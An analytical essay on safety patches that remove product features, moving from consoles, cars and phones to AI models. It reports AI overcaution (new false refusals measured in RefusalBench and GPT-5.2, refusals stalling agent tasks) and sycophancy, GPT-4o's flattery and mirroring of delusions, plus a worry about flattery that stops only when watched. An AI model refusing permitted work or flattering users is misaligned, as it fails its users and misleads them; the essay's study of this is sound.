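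Removing the function did not solve the wider problem of cars failing to stop completely. Fortune (2023) reported that in February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 of its vehicles with the test software because the software might cause crashes. One of the regulator's examples was a failure to come to a complete stop. Tesla could switch off a function that its engineers had named and given a setting, but making sure that the car always stops was a bigger job.

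### Volkswagen's unlawful repair

Between 2011 and 2013, Austrian drivers bought Volkswagen diesel cars with software that detected laboratory approval tests and controlled the exhaust differently during them than on the road. Volkswagen admitted wrongdoing in 2015 and issued an update that was supposed to make the cars comply with EU rules. There was a better case for calling this update a repair than there was for the other companies' updates, because the buyers had paid for cars that met the emission limits but got cars that did not.

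The update created a new problem because, according to Agence Europe's *‘Dieselgate’, Court of Justice of EU rules Volkswagen’s software update illegal*, the software met European standards only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. Austrian winters are mostly colder than that. Buyers asked the Austrian courts to cancel their purchases, and the courts referred questions about EU law to the Court of Justice.

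On July 14, 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that software that weakens a car's emission controls at normal temperatures is a prohibited "defeat device". Its press release, *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022), added that the fault is not minor, so EU law does not in principle prevent a buyer from cancelling the sale. Volkswagen, however, said the ruling confirmed that its software was legal, according to Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (2022). The law makes an exception for devices that are needed, for instance, to protect the engine, and the parties had argued over it in *GSMB Invest GmbH & Co. KG v Auto Krainer Gesellschaft mbH* (2021). But that exception is hard to apply to software that weakens the controls at normal temperatures for most of the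 year.

Somebody therefore had to measure the cars' emissions after the update, in ordinary driving weather, to establish whether it had repaired them. A chatbot likewise needs testing in ordinary use after its developer announces that it has fixed a dangerous behaviour. Steven Adler feared that GPT-4o might stop flattering people only when somebody would notice. A model that did so would behave much like Volkswagen's original software. Under EU consumer law, a patch that left the fault in place would also be hard to justify as a change necessary for conformity.

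### Who paid for the change

| Update | What owners lost | Could they refuse it? | What they could get | Did a court settle the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3, 2010 | Linux on the console | Yes, by giving up online play and newer discs | Up to $65 from a settlement | Only partly; the advertising claims ended in a settlement |
| Peloton Tread+, 2021 | Use without a code and, at first, without a membership | The update was automatic, but they could return the treadmill | A full refund or a free move, and later a repair | No; Peloton made an agreement with the regulator |
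| Tesla rolling stop, 2022 | A function that skipped full stops | Only by refusing all later software | Nothing | No; Tesla issued a recall |
| Pixel 4a, 2025 | About half the battery's capacity | Not in practice | A battery, $50 or $100 in credit | No; Google ran its own scheme |
| Volkswagen diesels | No named feature; the cars still broke emission rules | Not at issue | Possible cancellation of the sale | Yes, on how to interpret EU law |

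What customers received depended less on how serious the danger was than on how much the product was worth to them afterwards and whether the maker had caused the fault. Tesla's function could have caused a collision, but owners got nothing, and a Tesla still drives well if it has to stop at every sign. Some Pixel 4a owners got $50 for a battery that could burn them. A phone that dies in minutes is nearly useless, and its owner did nothing to cause that. A good safety reason can justify a change without settling who should pay for it.

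Sony is the exception, because it gave a security reason for removing something valuable but paid very little. Its reason was also the least convincing. Sony did not describe a danger to people who used Linux on their consoles, and the district court wrote that the update was "ostensibly" for enhancing security or protecting intellectual property. No court decided what the update's main purpose was, but if it was to protect Sony's own interests, there was a stronger case for Sony to bear the cost.

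Companies might reasonably object that they would patch more slowly if they had to compensate everyone who lost something to a safety patch. Peloton's recall offers weak evidence for this. The regulator's acting chairman said it had taken weeks of intense negotiation, although he did not say that refunds were the sticking point. Google, however, paid owners and still sent its update to every Pixel 4a at once. The objection is strongest when a patch protects strangers, as Tesla's did, because a delay then endangers people other than the customers who would be compensated.

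### When the customer owns no device

A chatbot subscriber is like a PS3 owner who has access to the online network but no console. Under Judge Seeborg's reasoning, the subscriber is in a weak position. He thought Sony had wronged nobody, because owners who refused the update kept a working console and had no right to the network anyway. The subscriber has only a service, which the company may close or change unless it has promised otherwise.

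A more recent ruling from the same district court supports the same conclusion. Google had offered some users a free version of Google Apps, a set of hosted office programs, since 2006. It discontinued the free version in 2022, and the users sued as a class. Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026) reports that Judge P. Casey Pitts found that the contract allowed Google to do this and that it was not unfair under California law. Cooley represented Google, so its account leaves out the users' stronger arguments. Still, the court ruled on the claims themselves instead of approving a settlement, and its judgment covered the whole class.

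The ruling's main limit is that it involved users who were not paying. A court might be less lenient toward a company that charges $20 a month for a coding assistant and then stops it from coding. But in their American terms, Anthropic and OpenAI also reserve broad rights to change their services, and a similar warning helped Sony defeat the warranty claims. As in Sony's case, claims about what the company told people before they paid would be the most likely to survive.

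Seeborg relied heavily on the owners' choice to install the update. The owners had also accused Sony of breaking a computer misuse law, and he rejected this claim because nobody had damaged their consoles without permission. A subscriber never presses "install", so a company can't claim that she agreed to a particular patch in the way a PS3 owner did. But Anthropic doesn't need her permission to add a classifier to Fable 5, because it is changing its own computers, not hers.

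She also has less money at stake. A PS3 owner had spent several hundred dollars and could not get them back by leaving, while most subscribers can cancel and lose at most the rest of the month's fee. If the programmer lived in California, she could try the unfairness test that the Ninth Circuit applied to Sony. Her harm is one blocked request, which another model answered. She could avoid further harm by cancelling, although that would be harder if she had a year's subscription or months of work set up around the model. She would very probably lose once her harm was weighed against the classifier's real benefit to other people. A subscriber who had paid for a year in advance and had a third of her requests blocked could show a more serious harm that was harder to avoid, but it would still have to outweigh the same benefit.

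Some users of AI models can refuse updates, much as console owners can. A person who runs gpt-oss-20b on her own computer can refuse every update without losing access to a network, which Sony's terms did not allow. A developer who pins a snapshot has only some of this control, because she can keep using the same weights only until the provider retires them. The US Air Force also had limited control over the PS3s it had bought for computing. According to the lawsuit against Sony, it could go on using them but would find it difficult to replace any that broke.

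Tesla's case is the most similar to Fable 5's new classifier in purpose, since both companies removed something to protect people who were not their customers. The effects differ, because Tesla removed only the behaviour it considered dangerous, while Anthropic's filter also stops ordinary debugging. A programmer blocked by the filter is more like the Peloton owner who wanted to run and found that she needed a membership. The protection was worth having, but it restricted more than its purpose required, or at least more than a better version might.

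Peloton eventually let people run without paying, and Google gave Pixel 6a owners new batteries that made the limits unnecessary. Anthropic did something similar when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. A classifier that could recognise ordinary debugging would help the programmer much more than a refund of a few dollars.

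## New refusals and tighter agent permissions

Anthropic might reply that the programmer has lost nothing, because it never sold her help with cyberattacks. A company can defend almost any new refusal this way:

1. Nobody can buy a right to harmful output.
2. The patch blocks only harmful output.
3. Therefore the patch takes away nothing the customer bought.

The argument appeals to companies because it doesn't depend on the contract or the advertising. It is valid if "harmful" means the same thing in both premises, but it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true.

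### What "harmful" has to mean

If harmful output means help with a crime against somebody else, it is hard to argue that anyone can buy a right to it. Courts generally won't enforce a contract to help with a crime, and Tesla's customers had no good claim to a function that let their cars roll past stop signs. But very few patches block only such output, because filters act on requests, which don't reliably reveal the user's intention.

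A company can avoid this problem by counting anything that someone could use to do harm. Anthropic's biology safeguards come close to that. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of a snake venom. A drug researcher and somebody building a weapon may therefore ask for much the same help. Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August 2026 but kept sending requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. It acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

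With this wider meaning, the claim that nobody can buy a right to harmful output is false, because universities sell chemistry courses and bookshops sell guides to picking locks. Whether a toxicologist was entitled to help from her chatbot then depends on what the company sold her, which the argument was supposed to make irrelevant.

Fable 5's biology customers lost nothing, but only because the strict filter was there from the start. Anthropic warned in its launch announcement that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it aimed to reduce false alarms later. Customers who start with a strict filter mostly gain from later changes. The programmer, however, had already used Fable 5 for debugging when the new classifier arrived. A company that is unsure about a danger can avoid many disputes by starting strict, though it will frustrate people in the meantime.

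The definition of "harmful" can be broader still. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. The quoted passage describes safeguards that make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development in general, though it said it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Developing language models is lawful, and some customers do it for a living. If Anthropic had added this limit six months after launch, those customers would have lost useful help with their work, even if the limit was wise.

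Some adults also want help with things that endanger only themselves, such as climbing alone in winter or fasting for several days. Both are generally legal, and people can buy books about them. A company doesn't have to offer this help, just as a bookshop doesn't have to stock the books. But if it sold a general assistant that gave such help and then patched it to refuse, the danger of climbing doesn't show that the climber lost nothing.

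The better reason for refusing the climber is that a chatbot can't always tell a considered choice from a crisis, or an adult from a child. That may well justify the patch, but she still loses something she could lawfully use, for the sake of other people's safety.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

Even if "harmful" means only help with crimes against others, the argument fails whenever a patch causes false refusals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports feedback from users that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it should have been able to answer safely.

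OpenAI's example is a request for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant first declined to help with hitting a real target, then offered to explain the physics for learning or fiction and asked which the user wanted. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for details such as the arrow's speed and started calculating. OpenAI notes that the older model eventually answered, so a researcher counting refusals would have to decide whether to include its response.

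In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI had already explained that yes-or-no refusals suit dual-use subjects badly, because a model can often answer safely in general terms. The company therefore moved towards "safe completions", in which the model helps as far as it safely can. This approach seems to have gone wrong in GPT-5.2 Instant's archery answer, which didn't flatly refuse the request but included a long list of restrictions that it didn't call for.

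The rate of false refusals depends heavily on the subject. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless prompts in tests about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. The classifier, however, was still blocking biologists' questions.

Companies also tend to publish how much a figure has improved rather than the figure itself. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after changes Anthropic announced around the start of September. That could mean a fall from 50 interventions to 20, or from 5 to 2. For the newer Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyber tasks, and said its classifiers would still block some harmless requests. The company expected fewer false alarms than at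 Fable 5's launch, but more interventions than with Opus 5.

The reported tightening of Google's Gemini in August 2026 is much less certain. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that the app had started blocking ordinary fiction. One user said the app had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a possible security risk. The article traces the change to an app version released around August 26, whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The app's rating in Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

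This evidence is weak. A falling rating doesn't show why people were unhappy, and Google can presumably change its filters without releasing a new version of the app. The article also gives two dates for one of its main sources, a user's safety report. August 9 is before the update, and September 9 is the day after the article appeared. Some users probably did run into false refusals, but it is unclear whether or when Google changed the filters.

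### Counting what stopped working

To find out what a patch took away, a tester has to give the same requests to the old and new versions. Suppose the old version refuses 40 of 1,000 harmless prompts. The new version answers 30 of those 40 but refuses 50 that the old version answered.

| | New version answers | New version refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version answers | 910 | 50 | 960 |
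| Old version refuses | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The patched model refuses 50 requests that it used to answer and answers 30 that it used to refuse. The company can truthfully announce that false refusals rose by only two percentage points, from 4% to 6%, but that figure leaves out most of the new refusals because it is a net change. The people affected by the new refusals may not be the ones who benefit from the new answers.

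Researchers call each of the 50 a negative flip, meaning a request that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers, defined as the number of flips divided by the number of test cases. Here that is 50/1,000, or 5%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide instead by the cases the old version got right, which gives 50/960, or about 5.2%. The second figure is probably more useful to customers because it is the share of working uses that broke.

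When a company publishes only the totals, readers can still work out a range for the number of negative flips. There must be at least 20, the net increase in refusals, and at most 60, the new version's total refusals. That range is too wide to be useful here, but it narrows when the old version refused very little.

A count of flips gives every prompt equal weight, but customers care more about losing a request they make fifty times a day than one they made once out of curiosity. The test prompts therefore need to resemble how customers use the product.

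### Twenty-three new refusals and no reversals

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) makes this comparison for harmless scientific work. It contains 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 groups of three. Within each group, the task stays the same but the target gets more dangerous. In one group, the user wants to design a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein in the first prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second, and a bacterial toxin on a US government control list in the third. The researchers gave every prompt to each of 19 models five times, and a panel of other models judged whether the answers were refusals.

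Three of the 19 were successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. In only six of 703 matched pairs of answers did one of versions 4.5 and 4.6 refuse when the other did not, three in each direction, so chance variation was small. Opus 4.7 then refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Of those 23, 21 concerned ordinary human proteins. The refusal rate for such prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, so Opus 4.7 refused roughly two-thirds of the harmless requests that had worked before.

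The study found no safety gain to offset this. Opus 4.6 had already refused all the prompts about the most dangerous targets and all 15 further prompts that the researchers designed to be plainly harmful, so Opus 4.7 could not do better on either test.

Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. None of the RefusalBench prompts contains a disguised task of this kind, so the company could answer that the researchers tested the wrong threat. A filter that blocks more ordinary research might catch more of these attackers, but this one blocked so much that Anthropic ought to have evidence that it does.

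Grok 4.20, made by xAI, refused all 15 of the plainly harmful prompts but only 3% of the harmless ones, which suggests that many of Opus 4.7's extra refusals were avoidable. Those refusals look like a misfunction by the test that Floridi and his co-authors apply to side effects, since a comparable product avoids them. The comparison isn't perfect, because Grok also helped with almost a fifth of the requests about the most dangerous targets, which Anthropic may consider too many.

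The study compares model versions rather than one product before and after a patch. Almost all of the Claude refusals cited safety policy, which suggests to Weidener and colleagues that a filter produced them, not the model's own judgement of each case. They tested all the versions in the same month, so if Anthropic had changed the filter on Opus 4.6 since releasing it, the results would not show how it behaved for its first customers. Protein design is also a small and unusually sensitive field, so these refusal rates can't be generalized to everyday conversations.

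### The figures #keep4o circulated

The #keep4o campaign relies on such a comparison in its complaint to OpenAI. Subscribers who use its template letter tell the company that false refusals rose from 4.0% with GPT-4o to 17.7% with GPT-5.2. The figures come from *When Better Means Less* (2026), a preprint published four days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

The #keep4o template letter describes the research as 2,310 trials, but only 527 of them tested for false refusals. That test put 60 questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If each model gave about a third of the answers, GPT-4o refused roughly 7 times and GPT-5.2 roughly 31 times, and each model must have answered most questions about three times. A model's repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence, so the result is less certain than it would be with 527 independent answers.

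The percentages also depend on what counts as a refusal. A program produced the 4.0% and 17.7% figures. When five language models judged the answers by a stricter standard that included borderline refusals, the rates were 15.2% and 42.8%. GPT-5.2 refused much more often by either method, which is consistent with OpenAI's own admission about GPT-5.2 Instant. The direction of the change is therefore believable, but 17.7% is only one estimate of GPT-5.2's false refusal rate. The preprint lists Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, as one of its two affiliations.

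The bigger limitation is that the study compares different models. GPT-5.2 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides its safety training, so the figures can't show what any particular patch did. This matters less for the campaign, which objects to GPT-4o being replaced. OpenAI directed GPT-4o's users to the newer models, so they faced roughly this difference, although the researchers tested the models through the API and not in ChatGPT.

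Here the totals are enough to estimate how many harmless requests stopped working. Because GPT-4o refused so few, the share must be between 13.7% and 17.7%, at least on this test. These numbers were also going out of date by March, when the campaign published its guide, because OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3.

### Updating a model without breaking what worked

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) extended the idea of negative flips to language tasks and found them to be common after even the slightest changes in how developers trained a model. Average scores can hide these flips. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey, even though Qwen3 was about four percentage points more accurate overall.

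In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured flips in several families of open-weight models and tried to prevent them. They adapted each version to a task by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong and slightly more went from wrong to right.

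Their remedy is to train the new version's adapter further. This training pulls the adapter's probabilities towards those of the new model when it predicts the next token correctly, and towards those of the old model when it doesn't. On HellaSwag, this cut the negative flips by about 40%, to 6.1% of all answers, and raised accuracy to 79.53%.

The method worked much less well when the new model was far better than the old one. When Phi 1 was updated to Phi 1.5, it removed only about 5% of the flips on the same test and lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by three points. Echterhoff and colleagues found the most flips, and the largest improvements, when the two versions were about equally good. That is encouraging for safety patches, which usually leave a model's general ability about the same.

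Unlike in these tests, a company making a safety patch wants some of the old answers to disappear. If it trained the patched model to resemble the old one on every request, it could bring back the behaviour it was trying to remove. It would first have to separate the requests whose answers should change from those whose answers should stay the same, and classifiers already get that judgement wrong.

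Another approach is to predict which requests will flip and send those back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, on six updates and six sets of problems. None worked in every case. When they returned the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model, only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a small coding test. For many safety patches this approach wouldn't be acceptable, because the old model has the fault that the patch is meant to fix.

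The closest research to a refusal patch is *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). Its method, ReFrain, makes a model abstain from unanswerable questions by adding a veto that can replace an answer with an abstention. The answering model stays the same. To limit the loss of correct answers, the researchers set the veto's threshold by measuring that loss on held-out data.

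A company could set up a safety classifier in a similar way. It might let the classifier block at most 1% of the harmless requests that currently work, then catch as many harmful ones as that limit allows. This seems sensible for a filter against abusive language. For biological weapons, where a single missed request could be catastrophic, the company might reasonably decide how many harmful requests it must catch and accept however many harmless ones are blocked as a result. Either way, the company would have measured the loss of working uses before customers discovered it.

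### Leaving with a refund

Defenders of refusal patches would be more honest if they admitted that some customers lose lawful uses. The company may still install the patch, but those customers can leave and get a refund for the unused time, as Article 19 already allows some EU subscribers to do. The programmer then can't veto a filter that protects strangers from cyberattacks, but Anthropic has to acknowledge her loss.

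This reply handles dual-use work and risky hobbies better than the original argument, because nobody has to decide whether the lost use was harmful. It also gives the company a reason to keep its filters narrow, since each false refusal may drive away a customer. There are signs of this pressure even without a legal right to a refund. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. By then, Anthropic had loosened its safeguards, though it had planned to do so since June.

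But a refund returns only the fee, which may be a small part of the loss. Weidener and colleagues point out that scientists now connect language models to chains of other programs, and one refusal can stop the whole chain. A laboratory that has spent three months building such a system won't recover much by cancelling a subscription.

Switching models also helps only if there is a suitable alternative. Biology researchers have alternatives, since RefusalBench found that models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of identical prompts. But some of the most permissive models also answered nearly all of the plainly harmful prompts. If a strict patch drives ordinary researchers to those models, their makers gain customers with little improvement in safety. A company that cares about the danger therefore has its own reasons to avoid false refusals.

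For some professionals, verified access is better than a refund. Through one programme, Anthropic gives people in the life sciences several of its models with more permissive biology safeguards once it has verified who they are. They get the lost use back, and the filter stays in place for everyone else. But they have to identify themselves and wait for approval, and a hobbyist who debugs her own code may have no employer or institution to vouch for her.

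### Refusals in the middle of a task

False refusals do more damage when a model works as an agent, because a long task gives it many chances to refuse. Anthropic ran cyber-related tests on Claude Sonnet 5 in its coding agent, Claude Code. It reports that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

Suppose a coding task takes 30 steps, and the agent has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing at each step, independently of the others. It finishes the task with a probability of 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If a patch raises that chance of refusal to 2%, the probability of finishing falls to 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so almost 20 more tasks in every 100 fail. Real refusals tend to cluster in certain subjects, so nearly all of some customers' tasks could fail even if other customers noticed no change.

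The company can keep a refusal from ending an agent's task by letting a weaker model take over, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, though the work will be worse. A test of single prompts would record the same number of refusals with or without this fallback, so for agents it is better to count how many whole tasks the old and new versions complete.

### Defaults, approvals and hard limits

An agent can also lose permission to act on its own. For example, a travel agency might pay for an agent to answer 200 routine booking enquiries every night, and a company might want to make that agent safer.

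The company might change a default so that the agent saves its replies as drafts instead of sending them. The owner may lose one night's work before she notices. Such a change matters because many people never look at their settings, and Claude Code's users noticed when Anthropic lowered the tool's default effort level. But an owner who knows about the new default can switch sending back on and keep what she bought.

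Alternatively, the company might add an approval step that she can't turn off. If she spends 15 seconds checking each reply, 200 replies take her 50 minutes every morning, and a customer who wrote at eleven at night has to wait until she arrives. The agent still writes every reply, but it no longer works unattended, which was the reason for paying for an agent rather than a chatbot.

A hard limit removes an action altogether. The owner loses very little if the agent can no longer issue refunds above €500 and the agency handles three of those a month, but the product is useless to her if the agent can no longer email anyone outside the agency.

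Of these changes, the compulsory approval step reduces the agent's autonomy most directly, even though it sounds milder than a hard limit. A hard limit may have a larger or smaller effect, depending on how often the agent needs the forbidden action. The owner could compare the two by counting the enquiries the agent handled from start to finish without her, before and after each change.

A company's promises to its customers also matter. OpenAI describes its "dots" as agents whose owners set what they may do alone, so making owners approve every action would contradict that description. A new limit on an action that the company never advertised and few owners used would be much easier to defend.

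The right kind of restriction also depends on who is in danger. An approval step protects the owner from the agent's mistakes, such as deleting a mailbox she needs. It doesn't protect strangers from the owner, because somebody who wants to break into another company's network will approve every step. To protect strangers, the AI company needs a hard limit or outside monitoring. If only the owner is at risk, a safer default is often enough, since she can decide to accept the risk. An AI company that responded to a wave of cyberattacks by making every owner approve every email would greatly reduce autonomy and stop very few attackers.

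The travel agency could send the replies overnight again if a model approved them instead of a person, as OpenAI's agent service allows. But that model can wrongly deny a harmless request, so the owner would still need to check in the morning how many enquiries were waiting for her.

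## Changed personalities and users' trust

The owner of the travel agency can count the enquiries her agent no longer finishes, but the loss is harder to measure when a chatbot still answers every question and has become cooler, blunter or less playful. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and when the companion app Replika changed how its chatbots behaved, some users wrote about the change as they would about a death. If a model's personality is part of the product, those companies changed something their customers had bought.

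### Tools, tutors and companions

One view is that a chatbot's tone is only a default. People pay for answers, the company picks a sensible way of phrasing them, and anyone who dislikes it can make it warmer or cooler with settings like ChatGPT's. On this view, a patch that makes a chatbot less effusive is a small nuisance that a customer can fix in a minute.

The opposing view is that some people choose a model for its particular manner. A novelist who has worked with one for a year knows what sort of suggestions it makes and how to get better ones. A setting can make that model's successor warmer without making it recognisable. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user who called the character in ChatGPT Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

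Each view fits some products better than others. For a tool, tone is mostly a default setting. If Claude starts answering the programmer more drily, it still debugs her code, and she may be able to bring the jokes back with a line of instructions.

An AI tutor's manner is part of the product to the extent that it helps the student learn. Suppose a student pays for a mathematics tutor that gives hints and is patient with mistakes. A patch that made it hand over the answers would change how it teaches, even if every answer were correct. If a patch instead stopped it praising wrong answers, its manner would also change, but the student would probably learn more.

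A paid companion's manner is most of the product, so a customer whose companion turns cold loses most of what she pays for, even if everything it tells her is true and safe. Replika, for example, sells subscriptions that let customers choose whether their chatbot is a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) gives the price as $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life.

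ChatGPT is hard to classify because OpenAI sells it as a general assistant and some people use it as a companion. OpenAI gave those users some encouragement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, Sam Altman repeatedly cited *Her*, a film about a man's romance with an operating system, as a guiding vision for ChatGPT. A company that promotes a product's personality can't easily claim later that the personality was only a default. For most subscribers, a reasonable test is whether the settings restore enough of the old manner for their purposes, though Rui's friend would probably say that no setting could.

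### GPT-4o from replacement to retirement

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch presentation.

Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the older models disappeared from a customer's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived, and that old conversations opened in the closest new equivalent. OpenAI removed the older models because its long list of options confused people. Many had stayed with GPT-4o only because it was the default, and GPT-5 was meant to choose for them. Developers could still use the old models through the API.

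The next day, Altman announced on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and that OpenAI would watch their usage before deciding how long to keep it. By August 12 it was back in the menu for all paying users, but not for free users. "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice", Altman wrote.

On September 2, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model whichever model the user had selected, so subscribers who chose GPT-4o would not always get its answers. On September 27, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that a switch could happen in the middle of a chat about a sensitive or emotional topic. People who confided in GPT-4o could therefore lose it just when they wanted to talk about something painful, while somebody drafting a business plan would rarely notice. This safety patch was much narrower than removing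 the model, but it targeted the use that attached subscribers valued most.

Questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestream Altman held in October. He said some users loved the model and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". According to The Decoder, he also promised to keep it available to paying adults.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI said that its newer models offered the warmth and creative help that subscribers had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some people.

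That 0.1% may still be about 100,000 people a day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, and it could be several times that, according to The Decoder. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI appears to have counted all ChatGPT users, including free users, who had been unable to select GPT-4o since August. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

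Subscribers who moved to the API to keep GPT-4o may not have found the same model there. On February 17, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the version used in ChatGPT. As of August 2026, according to Wu, the newest GPT-4o snapshot in the API dated from November 2024. That snapshot predates later changes OpenAI made to the model's personality.

### Loved and feared for the same trait

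OpenAI's announcement didn't mention any danger from GPT-4o. But according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, officials said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer alternatives.

In early February 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide or had mental breakdowns, and at least one who killed another person. No court had tested the allegations by then. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. A support group's list can't be used to estimate how common such delusions are. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, so it would appear in many cases even if it were no more dangerous than other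 models.

A plausible reason GPT-4o was more dangerous is that OpenAI trained it on users' preferences between millions of pairs of slightly different answers. People often prefer the answer that takes their side, and the model became very good at mirroring their feelings and encouraging them. The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was an extreme form of this, but the version it restored still flattered people.

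A chatbot that mirrors users' feelings and praises them can comfort somebody who feels that nobody listens. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. But if a man tells the chatbot that his neighbours are poisoning him, and it mirrors his fear and praises his vigilance, it strengthens a delusion. The chatbot has only his account and can't check it. A good friend would be just as warm to both men but would contradict the second one.

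A patch that makes the model less agreeable will therefore protect some people and take support away from others. Nobody has published a count of either group. Estrella's story is good evidence that the model helped somebody, and the lawsuits may turn out to be good evidence that it harmed others, but weighing the help against the harm requires knowing how many similar cases there are.

If safety was a main reason for the retirement, OpenAI should have said so. A subscriber who uses the model can fairly object to losing it because few others use it. She might more readily accept a warning about delusions, which might also prompt her to reexamine her own conversations. Google made a similar mistake when it said its update for a fire-prone phone battery was for "stability".

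### What people posted about losing GPT-4o

Lai collected 1,482 English posts from X with the hashtag #keep4o, posted by 381 accounts between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read all of them. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One person who ran a creative business called losing the model without notice "a huge blow". Most of the posts, 59%, fit none of the study's ten categories.

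Lai also tested whether people protested differently when they felt OpenAI had taken away their choice. A program searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice and for language about rights or consent. Of the posts that explicitly described losing a choice, 31% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. Expressions of grief were about equally common in both groups.

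The increase came entirely from only 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which mentioned rights. The two measures also overlap in meaning, since someone who complains that a company forced a change on her is already complaining about consent. Many protesters probably objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to the new model, but the posts don't show that offering a choice would have prevented the protest.

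Wu's collection is much larger and covers the whole dispute. It contains 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. About 40% of these gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or answer quality, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two headings.

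Users made a demand in nearly half of the posts. The most common demand, in 46% of them, was for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 42% users asked it to restore or keep the model. Users asked for compensation or a similar remedy in only 311 posts, about 1%. A right to leave with a refund would have given most of these people very little of what they wanted.

The percentages are approximate. Wu has so far checked only the language models' coding of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts. A single person recoded that sample, and their codes agreed only moderately with the models' on several categories.

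Neither collection shows how many ChatGPT users missed GPT-4o. People who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag, and the most upset could post repeatedly. The accounts in Wu's collection averaged almost ten posts each. So the 27% in Lai's study is a share of posts by people who joined a campaign, not of GPT-4o's users. People also write for an audience on X, which may make their grief sound stronger or more polished. A post can't show whether the writer's attachment had been good for them, or how they felt three months later.

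A study of Reddit avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on a protest hashtag. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) gathered 668,063 posts from 20 forums about AI and used a language model to classify opinions. They then compared equal periods before and after each major release. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI release they examined. Complaints about removed features, forced upgrades, and broken routines for writing and coding also increased.

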